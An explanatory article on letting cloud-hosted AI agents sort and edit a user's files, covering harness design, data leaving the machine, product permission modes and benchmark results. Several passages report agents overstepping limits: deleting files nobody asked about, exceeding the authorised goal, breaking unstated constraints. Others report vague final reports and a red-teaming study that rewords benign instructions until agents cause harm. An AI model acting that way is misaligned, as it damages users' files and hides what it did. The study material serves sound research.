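# Delegating computer tasks to cloud-hosted AI agents: where unattended file work goes wrong

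## How a cloud-hosted agent works and reaches your files

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, receives their results and continues until it judges the task finished. It can sort a folder itself, whereas a chatbot only explains how. Since early 2026, several companies have sold general-purpose agents that run on a computer in a data centre and can also operate the customer's own machine to find, move and edit files and use other programs. Manus, from a Singapore-based start-up of the same name, and Computer, from the AI search company Perplexity, fit this description closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft sell similar products.

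The jobs advertised for these agents are mostly dull. In *Introducing My Computer*, its launch post of March 2026, Manus describes a florist with thousands of unsorted photos and an accountant with hundreds of invoices to rename, and promises both a result "in minutes". A slightly harder job of the same kind would be sorting a folder of 2,000 mixed files (letters, scans, photographs, spreadsheets, old downloads), 40 of which are tax documents. The user wants those 40 in their own folder and the rest sorted sensibly, and she wants to be away while the agent works.

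### The loop

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or move a cursor, so a second program, the harness, carries out the actions that the model requests, returns the results and enforces the user's permissions. One such request, for example to read a file or run a command, is a tool call. A run, meaning one attempt at a task, goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction, together with the maker's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
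2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that lists a folder.
3. The harness compares the call with the permissions. It then executes the call, asks the user, or refuses.
4. The harness adds the outcome (some text, an error message, a screenshot) to the record of the run and sends the record back to the model.
5. The model replies with the next tool call, and steps 3 and 4 repeat, often dozens of times.
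6. At some point the model replies with ordinary text and no tool call. The harness treats that text as the final report and stops.

The model therefore ends a run by writing a closing message. The agent's maker can add a checking step before the run ends, but the basic loop has none, so it doesn't compare the message with the files in the folder.

The model works from the record of the run, which doesn't include the contents of files that no tool call has opened, or the end of a long result that the harness has cut off. If the user saves a new file into the folder halfway through, the file won't appear in the record until a later call lists the folder again. A command that moves 300 files may return nothing, and the model then has to make another call to find out where they went. The record also lacks anything the user knows but did not write down, such as the fact that "Henderson" is her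 accountant. Earlier work is usually missing too. According to Manus' *Introducing Cloud Computer*, a post of April 2026, an ordinary Manus task starts with no access to what the agent did the day before.

The record must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images the model can process at once. At three pages a file, the example folder comes to 6,000 pages, and each page added to the record takes up space, slows the work and costs money. Agents therefore tend to work from file names, search hits and extracts, and open few files in full. If the record still outgrows the window during a long run, the harness typically replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

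The same model can run slower or cost more in one harness than in another. Manus built a new harness, Cascade, for version 2.0 of its product. IT之家's *Manus：正组建团队开发面向国内市场的产品*, a Chinese news report of 28 September 2026, gives the company's own figures from one test configuration, in which Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), took 28.2% less time per task and cost 32% less to run. These figures don't measure whether the files ended up in the right place.

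### The first six calls on the example folder

Suppose the user has installed a desktop bridge, an app that lets the cloud-hosted agent read files, run commands or control programs on her machine. She selects the folder and types, "Find my tax documents, put them in one folder and sort the rest." The session might begin as follows, with invented figures.

1. **List the folder.** The command counts 2,000 files and prints their names. The harness cuts the output after 500 lines, so the model receives 500 names and a note that there are more.
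2. **Count by type.** The result is 820 PDFs, 610 images, 240 text documents, 190 spreadsheets and 140 files of other kinds.
3. **Search the names.** The command looks through all 2,000 names for words such as "tax" and "assessment", and returns 26 hits.
4. **Search inside the PDFs.** A short script extracts the text of the 820 PDFs and looks for the same words. It returns 64 files with one matching line each. It also reports that 150 PDFs yielded no text, probably because they are scans.
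5. **Look at one scan.** The harness sends the first page of one of those 150 files to the model as an image. The page is a property tax bill.
6. **Create a folder and move files.** The command makes a folder called "Taxes" and moves 22 files into it.

Only the sixth call changes anything on the disk. By then the model has received one page as a picture, 64 single lines of text and several hundred file names. It has received nothing from the contents of the 610 images, the 240 text documents or the other 149 scans, even though the one scan it opened was exactly what the user wanted. A careful agent would go through those 149 scans next, but the loop also allows a careless one to add the obvious matches to the folder, sort everything else by file type and report that the task went well.

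Although calls 4 and 5 changed nothing, call 4 sent lines from her financial papers to the maker's servers, and call 5 sent a whole tax bill.

### The cloud computer and the user's machine

A cloud computer is a remote virtual machine on which the agent works, with its own files, browser and command line. Manus starts every task in a temporary one, called a sandbox, which disappears when the session ends. Since April 2026, customers have also been able to pay for a persistent machine called Cloud Computer. It runs Ubuntu Linux around the clock and keeps its files between tasks. At launch, it had a command line but no graphical desktop. Manus says this machine cannot reach the files on the customer's own computer.

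In the example, an agent with only a cloud computer can't sort the folder until someone uploads its 2,000 files. The agent then works on copies, so its mistakes can't affect the user's originals. But the originals stay unsorted, and she has to download the sorted copies and decide what to do with the old folder.

The agent can also use the cloud computer's browser to work on websites that require a login. With Manus' *Cloud Browser*, the user signs in to a website once and the agent then acts within that session. If the site requires an SMS code or a CAPTCHA, the user gets a notification, takes over the browser, completes the check and hands control back. An unattended run can stall until the user does this. Manus stores the login data, including cookies, as encrypted files on its own servers and loads them into each new browser sandbox. The agent can therefore reach a tax form behind a bank's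 login page even when the user's computer is off.

The agent can also work on the user's own machine, and it can reach that machine and the user's accounts in several ways.

Through the bridge, the agent runs **commands** in the machine's terminal, a text window for typing instructions to the operating system. Manus' *What is the "My Computer" feature capable of?*, an undated help article, describes this as the main route to local files. Commands are fast because a single line can rename all 2,000 files, but an error in that line also affects all of them.

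**Screen control.** The harness takes a screenshot, the model replies with a position to click or text to type, and the harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. This works in programs that offer no commands, but each click takes a full turn of the loop, and the model receives only what is visible in the window, such as the 30 rows a file list shows at once.

**Connectors** are ready-made links to services such as mail, calendars and cloud storage. They let the agent act in the user's account without using the on-screen interface. Perplexity offers more than 400, according to Business Standard's *Perplexity brings on-device AI workflow to Macs with 'Personal computer'*.

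One job can use several of these. Manus gives the example of a person who is out without a laptop and needs a contract from their home computer. The agent finds the file there by command and emails it to the client through a Gmail connector. *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer* (Small, 2026) reports that Claude looks for a connector first and falls back on clicking and scrolling if it finds none.

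### What leaves the machine, what changes in place, what must stay on

The contents of local files can reach the cloud even when a product page describes local work as private, as many do. According to the documentation for Studio, Manus's current desktop app, the agent plans and decides each step in the Manus cloud, while the commands run on the user's computer. Choosing a folder uploads nothing. When the agent reads a file for a task, the file stays where it was, but its text is sent to the cloud as part of the task. Some functions upload whole files. For example, saving a version of a website sends a copy of its code.

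Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* describes a sample job for Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app that works on local files. It says that Cowork runs locally and that nothing gets uploaded. But the sample names Opus 4.5 as the model, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on servers, so any text the model reads has to leave the machine. The claim could be true of whole files but hardly of their contents, and a user with 40 tax documents should assume that the agent transmits whatever it reads.

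When the agent moves, renames or edits files by command, it changes the originals. Manus itself advises customers to copy the folder before the agent edits or renames many files. In Studio's two approval modes, the agent needs approval to change files outside the workspace, the folder the user has chosen, but its commands can read other files that the user's account can open without that approval. A search for "tax" could return lines from a folder the user never selected.

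Local work also depends on the user's computer. A Manus task started from a phone runs only while that computer is awake with Studio open, and the setting that prevents sleep works only on mains power. If a laptop goes to sleep on battery or its owner shuts it down, the job can stop halfway, with perhaps 900 files moved and 1,100 still in the old place. Work on a persistent cloud computer continues when the user closes her laptop, but it depends on the subscription. If the customer stops paying, Manus closes the machine and deletes the working files, though delivered results stay in the chat history.

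If a function does not work on the user's computer during a run, Manus may temporarily move the task to the cloud and label it "Switched to Cloud · Temporary". A user who chose local work for confidentiality would want to look for that label.

### The products compared

**Manus** shows how quickly approval rules can change. In March 2026 the company promised that every terminal command would need the user's explicit approval, with "Always Allow" as an option for trusted tasks. According to the help article on My Computer, however, commands run automatically once the user has authorised a folder, and only sensitive ones prompt a question. The current Studio app defaults to "Approve for me", in which an automatic review allows actions it rates as safe and blocks high-risk ones. "Ask for approval" is stricter and "Full access" is looser. The documentation is inconsistent about the strict mode.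 One passage lists four kinds of action that need approval, including network access and changes outside the workspace, while another says the mode asks before every local action. Before relying on this mode, a user can try a harmless rename to see whether a question appears.

Manus's ownership has also been unsettled. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company, and China's economic planning body prohibited the deal in April 2026. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus announced in August that, because of regulators' requirements, data some users had generated since the acquisition would have to be deleted. Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that some customers had to back up and restore their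 data and temporarily lost access. People who keep working files on an agent's cloud computer face this kind of risk regardless of what the agent does.

Perplexity, by contrast, started with an agent that ran only in the cloud. Computer, launched in February 2026, distributed work among 19 models. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, quotes chief executive Aravind Srinivas on the advantages of that design; he compared agents with broad access to a local machine, such as the open-source OpenClaw, to malware. Less than two months later, the company released Personal Computer, which gives its agent access to files and programs on a Mac. The change makes commercial sense because many of the tasks people want done involve files on their own disks, but the hazards Srinivas described remain.

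According to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026), Perplexity's Mac app can do tasks such as sorting a messy downloads folder, and its safeguards include a kill switch. Heavier work runs on Perplexity's servers. During set-up, the Mac's owner grants the app the accessibility permission, which lets it control the machine. Perplexity calls the agent's actions verifiable and reversible, but heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable* notes that tests would have to show how this works in practice.

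Perplexity has since moved more of the work onto the Mac. With Hybrid Compute, from September 2026, each task starts in the cloud and a local model on the Mac runs the sensitive steps. The app checks for sensitive content and asks before sending it out (Engadget, *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*). If the user starts the task on an iPhone, the local steps run only while the Mac is on and running Perplexity, according to MacStories. Voorhees (2026), in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*, reports a further mode from October in which both model and agent run on the Mac, online or offline, and send data to the cloud only with the user's approval. This is the most private of these arrangements for tax papers, but its model is probably weaker, since one that fits on a Mac has to be much smaller than those in data centres.

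Claude can work on local files through Cowork once the user grants access to a folder or the whole desktop. In March 2026, Anthropic added screen control for paying subscribers, at first only on macOS. Claude asks for permission before it takes control of the screen. Anthropic advises against using screen control with apps that hold sensitive data and has disabled some of those apps by default.

Hale (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, that Microsoft customers can assign an agent its own Cloud PC, a Windows computer that Microsoft hosts. This computer does not by itself contain anything from the user's disk.

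OpenAI's and Google's products are harder to classify. Business Standard, comparing Personal Computer with its rivals, said ChatGPT works mainly on files that users upload, and Google's Gemini reaches Gmail, Docs and Drive from Google's servers. This description fits the ordinary chat products better than it fits OpenAI's Codex, which Goldman counts among the agent tools.

| Product | Where the actions run | What the user must allow | What must stay on | Source |
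|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, cloud sandbox or Cloud Computer | Manus' servers | Uploads; logins for websites | Nothing at the user's end | Manus |
| Manus Studio | The user's Mac or Windows PC; planning in the cloud | A folder, a permission mode, each app under screen control | The computer, awake, with Studio open | Manus |
| Perplexity Computer at launch | Perplexity's servers | The task itself | Nothing at the user's end | Goldman |
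| Perplexity Personal Computer | The user's Mac; heavier work in the cloud | Accessibility control; sensitive actions | The Mac, with Perplexity running | MacRumors, heise online, MacStories |
| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | A folder or the desktop | The computer, with the Claude app open | Anthropic |

### What "without close supervision" covers

People who say that they let an agent work alone can mean rather different things.

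In Manus Studio's Full access mode, the user approves nothing, and commands run with all the rights of the user's account. Since version 2.0, a new e-mail, calendar entry or Slack message can also start a Manus workflow without anyone launching it.

More often the user approves by category. She allows one folder or one type of action, or leaves the decision to an automatic review, and the harness prompts her only when a call falls outside what she has allowed. This is the default in Studio. It protects against an agent that accesses other folders or the network, but does very little to prevent bad sorting. If the agent files 12 of the 40 tax documents under "Miscellaneous", no prompt appears, because each move is of an approved kind and stays inside the approved folder.

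Other users read only the final report, whatever permissions they have set. That report can leave a lot unclear, as in Anthropic's sample job, where the user asks Claude to organise a desktop by the contents of its files. The report lists five folders, for screenshots, photos, videos, documents and code projects, with a count for each. It adds that the agent removed three empty junk files and four empty folders, although the user had not mentioned deleting anything. Anthropic says Cowork requests confirmation before deleting anything that looks important, but the model determines what looks important. An agent could also assign four of the five categories from file names and extensions alone, so the user cannot tell from the report whether the agent opened any of the 24 documents.

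## Judging which tasks can be left unattended

Before leaving an agent unattended, a user needs to know how often it fully completes that kind of task and whether it could do the same task again next month. Researchers estimate both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on prepared computers, graded by a program. Scores for short and long tasks differ so much that a single score for "computer use" is of little help in deciding which tasks to leave unattended.

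### Half the points, a fifth of the jobs

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested agents on 108 long jobs in June 2026. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per job, and most jobs involve at least two programs or websites. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow rules in a PDF, pick the right amount from receipts that show several, match it to a bank charge, find the employee's ID in an earlier claim, and react to an email that arrives halfway through. It can ask a simulated user about anything that remains unclear.

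When the agent stops, a program compares the state of the machine with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task, and produces two scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines binary completion as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average share of checkpoints met per task. The checkpoints carry different weights. Mengqi Yuan, the benchmark's lead author, explained in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) that entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while the detail the whole job depends on earns much more.

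The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 a task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 a task, and MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% at $2.40. The cost per completed task was therefore roughly $350 for Opus 4.8, $200 for GPT-5.5 and $50 for MiniMax M3. MiniMax M3 was the cheapest by this measure, but the customer would have to pick out the one good result in about 22.

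With 108 tasks, each task is worth almost a percentage point, and chance could move a score of 20.6% by seven or eight points either way. The gap between Opus 4.8, at 20.6%, and its predecessor Opus 4.7, at 18.2%, therefore means little. The gap between 20.6% and 54.8% is more meaningful because both scores come from the same runs, graded in two ways.

Suppose a grader treated each of the 40 tax documents in the example folder as a checkpoint. An agent that found 38 would get a partial score of 95% but still fail the task. Which score matters depends on what the user can do with an incomplete result. For sorting photographs by year, 95% is excellent, and she may never notice the rest. But if she is preparing a tax return, the two missing documents could change what she owes.

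Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and every model in that comparison scored zero on longer ones. Each length group can contain only a modest number of tasks, so 163 minutes is only a rough limit. The results for the shortest tasks are perhaps more instructive, since even there more than three in four runs were incomplete.

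Allowing more steps helped only up to a point. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the *OSWorld 2.0* benchmark, keeps a leaderboard for it. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 4.6% at 150 steps, 13% at 300 and 13.9% at 500.

On an older set of tasks, OSWorld-Verified, the same Opus 4.8 reaches 83.5%. OSWorld-Verified is based on OSWorld, which has 361 tasks by Epoch AI's count. About 8% of these are deliberately impossible, and the agent should reply that they can't be done. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs. In June, the leading models' makers reported scores between 78.7% and 85.4%, according to a comparison by R&D World (2026). By August, the best agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2%.

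Length explains only part of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%. Yuan and colleagues chose tasks with features that agents find difficult, such as conflicting records and facts missing from the instruction. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks, which include rebuilding a part in a CAD program. So nobody can use the 20.6% to estimate the odds of success with a folder of letters and scans. The folder job is mechanically easier, because commands can do most of it, but it also depends on things the user knows and the agent doesn't.

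### Scores since June 2026

Newer models do considerably better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports 41.7% binary completion and a 77.9% partial score, averaged over five runs. Anthropic used the benchmark's August release, which changed some tasks, and added fixes to the set-up and grading. It warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

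Anthropic tested two older Claude models before and after those changes. Opus 5's partial score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Fable 5's rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the earlier scores. The new conditions seem to add about five to seven points. Fable 5.1 scored 23 points higher than Opus 4.8 did in June, so most of that gain probably comes from the model rather than the new conditions.

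OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, also in September, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The Astra figure isn't comparable with the 20.6%, because Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, classifies it as a partial score on the part of the August task set that runs offline, with simulated timing. The closest June figure is 54.8%, but it covers a different set of tasks.

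| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, run by the benchmark's team | Yuan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Maker's own run, $15.70 a task | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | August release with Anthropic's fixes | Anthropic |
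| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with Anthropic's fixes | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | Offline subset, best of three runs by the maker | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Offline subset, maker's own run | OpenAI |

Even a binary score should be read with some caution. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, with scores of 44.3% and 31.4%, and did not explain the difference. A change in the task release could explain it. The leaderboard had no entry for Astra, Fable 5.1, or the model that Anthropic launched on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

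A partial score can't be converted into a binary one. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completes fewer tasks. Snorkel AI also lists one run of Opus 5 at "high" effort with 68.9% partial and 36.9% binary, and one at the next setting up with 73.1% partial and 33.3% binary, although the difference in binary scores is about four tasks and could be luck.

Costs have also fallen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beats Fable 5's best result on the benchmark at just over a third of the cost.

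### One success and ten in a row

A user who sees an agent complete a task once can't tell whether it will do so reliably. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5 attempt each of the older, short OSWorld tasks ten times. It solved about 78% of them at least once and about 36% every time. On about 42%, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, even though the model and the instruction stayed the same.

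The usual measure for this is pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. To estimate it, researchers run each task x a number of times, n, count the successes, c_x, and calculate

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\binom{c_x}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all tasks. For instance, if an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so pass^2 for that task is 50%.

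An average success rate says surprisingly little about pass^k. Take an agent that averages 70%:

- If every task succeeds 70% of the time, and the runs are independent, pass^3 is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%.
- If 70% of the tasks always succeed and the others never do, pass^3 is 70%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2% in the same study, with a pass^3 of 61.2%. That is much closer to the second case, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. After one success on a task, the chance that the next two runs would also succeed was about 87% (61.2 divided by 70.2), compared with 49% under the first case.

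The pattern is stronger in a newer model. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 three times on each task of Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and data jobs that agents do through connectors and similar tools. It solved 77.8% of the tasks on average, 81.5% at least once and 73.1% all three times. About five in six failed runs were on tasks that the model failed all three times, so telling the agent to retry an unchanged task would seldom have worked.

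This is mildly encouraging for recurring tasks. A user who has thoroughly checked one month's invoice renaming has some reason to trust the next month's. But the next month's folder will contain different files, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that even purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, which shouldn't matter, can affect an agent's results. Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The GPT-5 agent's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's barely moved from its already low 35.7%.

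Randomness in the model only partly explains why an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time. A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to zero on three smaller models, so that the same input should always produce the same output. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Making each agent reuse one fixed plan brought Qwen back to 21.9%. All three still solved noticeably more tasks in an average run than they solved in every run. Customers of the larger models often can't switch the randomness off anyway. Clearer instructions had a more dependable effect.

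### Why 99% a step doesn't mean 37%

A common argument against long unattended runs multiplies the risk at each step. If an agent gets every step right with a probability of 99% and a job has 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, a job of about 100 steps would succeed 90% of the time. The calculation is correct, and it explains why small improvements in a model can make hopeless long jobs feasible, but it is a poor forecast for a particular job.

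The first problem is that "step" has no agreed definition. Opus 4.8 in its best configuration took an average of 103 steps per task, but made 482 tool calls in those steps. The formula gives 20.6% completion if reliability is 98.5% per step or 99.7% per call, and nobody measured either figure.

The formula also treats every error as final. In practice, an agent that mistypes a path gets an error message and tries another. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the 37% becomes 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, 90%. Repair therefore depends on whether a mistake produces a signal. A failed command usually does, but a command that moves the wrong 149 files runs without an error. Yuan and colleagues found that recovery and repair took up less than 7% of the agents' activity, and since many jobs ended incomplete, the agents probably missed many of their errors.

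The third problem is that the multiplication assumes misses are independent. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 on the Legal Agent Benchmark, made by the legal AI company Harvey, show how far off this can be. Each task supplies a brief request with a set of emails, spreadsheets and other documents, and the median task has 56 grading criteria. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average. If its misses were independent, it would meet all 56 about 0.5% of the time, and would succeed only 11% of the time even on the task with the fewest criteria, 23. It actually met every criterion on 19.1% of tasks, so the misses must be clustered, with many in some tasks and none in others.

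Long jobs are similarly hard to predict from short ones. A 96-minute job is as long as 48 two-minute tasks, and an 83.5% chance of success on each task would give about a 0.02% chance of completing all 48. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the long jobs.

Errors in the example folder would also cluster. An agent that decides early on to put off scans without readable text may miss every scanned tax document because of that one mistake. If it decides to open all the scans, it may well find every one. The number of tool calls that follow has little to do with the outcome. Users can judge the risk better by asking which decisions affect many files and whether a later step would expose a bad one.

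### Is computer use solved?

The companies that make these models tend to sound confident about them. OpenAI, for example, calls Astra the world's best computer-use model and tells customers they can trust its judgement and delegate tasks to it with peace of mind, including ones involving online forms, customer records and calendars. As evidence of Astra's restraint, it cites a test with hard or impossible tasks in which Astra never went beyond its authorised goal, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases.

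This view has considerable merit, because agents now complete nearly all the two-minute tasks that researchers used until recently to measure progress.

Yuan said in her talk that the older test was "nearly saturated", so her team built the harder one. They also found that agents rarely failed at basic clicking, typing or coding. Completion of the long jobs has roughly doubled since June, though changes to the tasks may account for some of that. Astra takes 40 minutes a task, compared with 1.6 hours for a person.

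So individual operations are largely solved, but whole jobs are not. The highest binary score on the long tasks is below 45%. On AutomationBench, the software company Zapier's test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 passes 31.4% of tasks, where passing requires meeting every condition. It passes 19.1% of the legal tasks, which are the closest match in these results to work on a folder of documents. OpenAI's 72.6% doesn't contradict this, because it counts points earned within each job.

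The restraint test measures whether an agent keeps within its authority, and an agent can do that while sorting a folder badly.

### Deciding about a particular job

A task's length is the easiest thing to estimate, but it's also easy to misjudge by counting files. At five seconds a file, a person would need 167 minutes to sort 2,000 files, which is past the point where every model in the June comparison scored zero. But Yuan and colleagues left out jobs that are long only because they repeat something. Sorting 610 photographs by date takes one script, which is no harder to write for 6,000. In the expense claim, each decision depends on what the agent found earlier, so it's better to judge length by the number of such decisions than by the number of files.

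The user should then ask what the agent would need to know that isn't in the files. Agents in the June tests did worst when they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or notice changes. The user can check by imagining a competent temp who has the folder and the instruction but can't call anyone. If the temp couldn't work out who "Henderson" is, the agent probably couldn't either, and it is more likely to guess than to stop and ask.

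Some mistakes can't be undone. A user who has a copy of a folder can restore it if an agent sorts it badly, but she can't take back a filed tax return or an email sent to a client. Completion scores don't cover these mistakes, because the benchmark reports its safety checks separately. For example, an agent can upload a code project as instructed but publish a secret access key along with it.

Finally, there is the time it takes to check the result. Suppose that a failed run is worthless but harmless, and that the check catches every failure. Delegation then saves time only if

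$$\text{checking time} < \text{chance of success} \times \text{time to do the job oneself}$$

For a 96-minute job, Fable 5.1's 41.7% leaves 40 minutes for writing the instruction and checking the result, and Opus 4.8's 20.6% leaves 20. Users have more time if they can repair a partly finished job, but delegating saves them nothing if they would have to redo the job to check it.

In the example job, the agent can sort photographs and old downloads unattended if the user has copied the folder first. Finding the tax documents is harder to leave unattended. She can open the 40 files the agent found in a few minutes, but any it missed are among the other 1,960. If she has last year's list and knows that there should be twelve bank statements, she can leave the search to the agent and count them when she gets back. Without such a list, she would have to look through the remaining files herself.

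## Writing the instruction

"Clean up my Downloads folder" could mean deleting old installers, sorting loose files into subfolders, or moving everything out so that the folder is empty. A colleague would probably ask which one the user wanted. An agent commits to one interpretation when it runs the first command that moves or deletes a file, usually without telling the user.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if its wording and the available context don't determine one sequence of actions. So the same request could be clear enough in a folder that holds only twelve old installers, or for an agent that has the user's filing rules from last year.

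### How a reading becomes a silent choice

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give examples from ordinary desktop tasks. One instruction was to make Times New Roman the default font. An agent built on GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the scoring script checked the default for all future documents. An agent built on Kimi 2.5 was told to add a note to a slide. It attached a comment, but the script checked for speaker notes.

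Neither choice produced an error message, and the record of the run doesn't show where the agent could have chosen differently. The final report, "I set the default font to Times New Roman," is true under both readings, so the user doesn't find out which one the agent followed until she opens a new document.

The choice can also change from one run to the next. Because the model's output is partly random, it may start one run with a script that sorts by file type and another with a script that sorts by year, and later calls in each run build on that first script. A user who wants the same result next month has to state the sorting rule in the instruction.

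### What clearer wording gained

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much of an agent's unreliability comes from unclear instructions. For each of 361 short OSWorld tasks, they gave GPT-5 the instruction, a screenshot and the scoring script, and asked it to find anything the script checked that the instruction left out. GPT-5 then added those details to the instruction in ordinary language, without turning it into a list of steps.

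One task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using Google Scholar. The new version of the instruction named the file, the address of his profile, the six columns in order and the publication to use. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

Adding detail sometimes made an instruction worse. The researchers corrected 25 of the rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had become impossible to fulfil and 5 revealed the answer. One rewrite had changed a request to brighten a picture into a request to darken it.

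In a second test, the agents could retry a failed task up to five times. After each failure, a language model playing the user wrote two to four sentences about what was wrong, based on the agent's actions and the scoring information. In a comparison test, the agents learned only that they had failed. The table gives pass^3, the probability that three runs of a task all succeed.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries, told only of the failure | Retries with feedback |
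|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude were as reliable in one attempt with a clear instruction as they were with up to five retries of the original. Kimi gained little from clarification alone, so clear wording may not help a weaker model much.

A real user should expect smaller gains, because she has no scoring script to show which details the agent will get wrong. The feedback also depended on a program that detected each failure, and a user who is away won't notice them.

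Some of the improvement came from changing the instructions to match errors in the checking scripts. One user asked for five addresses, but the script accepted exactly three. When the clarified instruction asked for three, the agents went from no successes in three runs to three successes in three. In another task, Claude switched off "Dim screen when inactive" as asked, but the script checked a different setting. The simulated user then told Claude exactly which setting to change.

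### Which omissions do the most harm

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gap in an instruction, using seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks. One version was complete. The other six left the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent may and may not do) either vague or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

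| Missing from the instruction | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instruction left out the goal, the agents usually didn't finish the work, which a user would notice. Leaving out the constraints didn't reduce the number of tasks they completed, but they broke the unstated rules in almost every run, and such a run looks like a success to the user.

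The 4.7% figure is partly due to the test's design. The researchers gave the agents tools that could reach protected data or go beyond the task's limits, and a folder of old downloads offers fewer such opportunities. The comparison with 98.7% is still useful because the same agents nearly always obeyed the rules when the instruction stated them. When the rules were vague, the agents stayed within them in only 46.6% of runs.

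Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs. If time or cost matters, they also suggest including a rule for when to stop searching. They didn't test this advice directly, but it fits their results.

### Why "clean up" is risky

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (February 2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues looked for innocent instructions that lead agents to do damage. A language model took 66 OSWorld tasks, proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each, and slightly reworded the instructions to make those harms more likely. Three other models screened out requests that sounded unnatural or openly asked for harm, leaving 361 starting points.

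An agent then carried out each reworded instruction on a test computer. If the agent did no harm, a model revised the wording based on what the agent had done, for up to ten rounds.

Claude 4.5 Haiku eventually caused harm from 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks with several programs. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. These results include only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Claude 4.5 Opus, tested on a smaller sample, reached 85.0% and 86.7%. Most of the harms were of low or medium severity, and human reviewers confirmed about four in five of those they checked.

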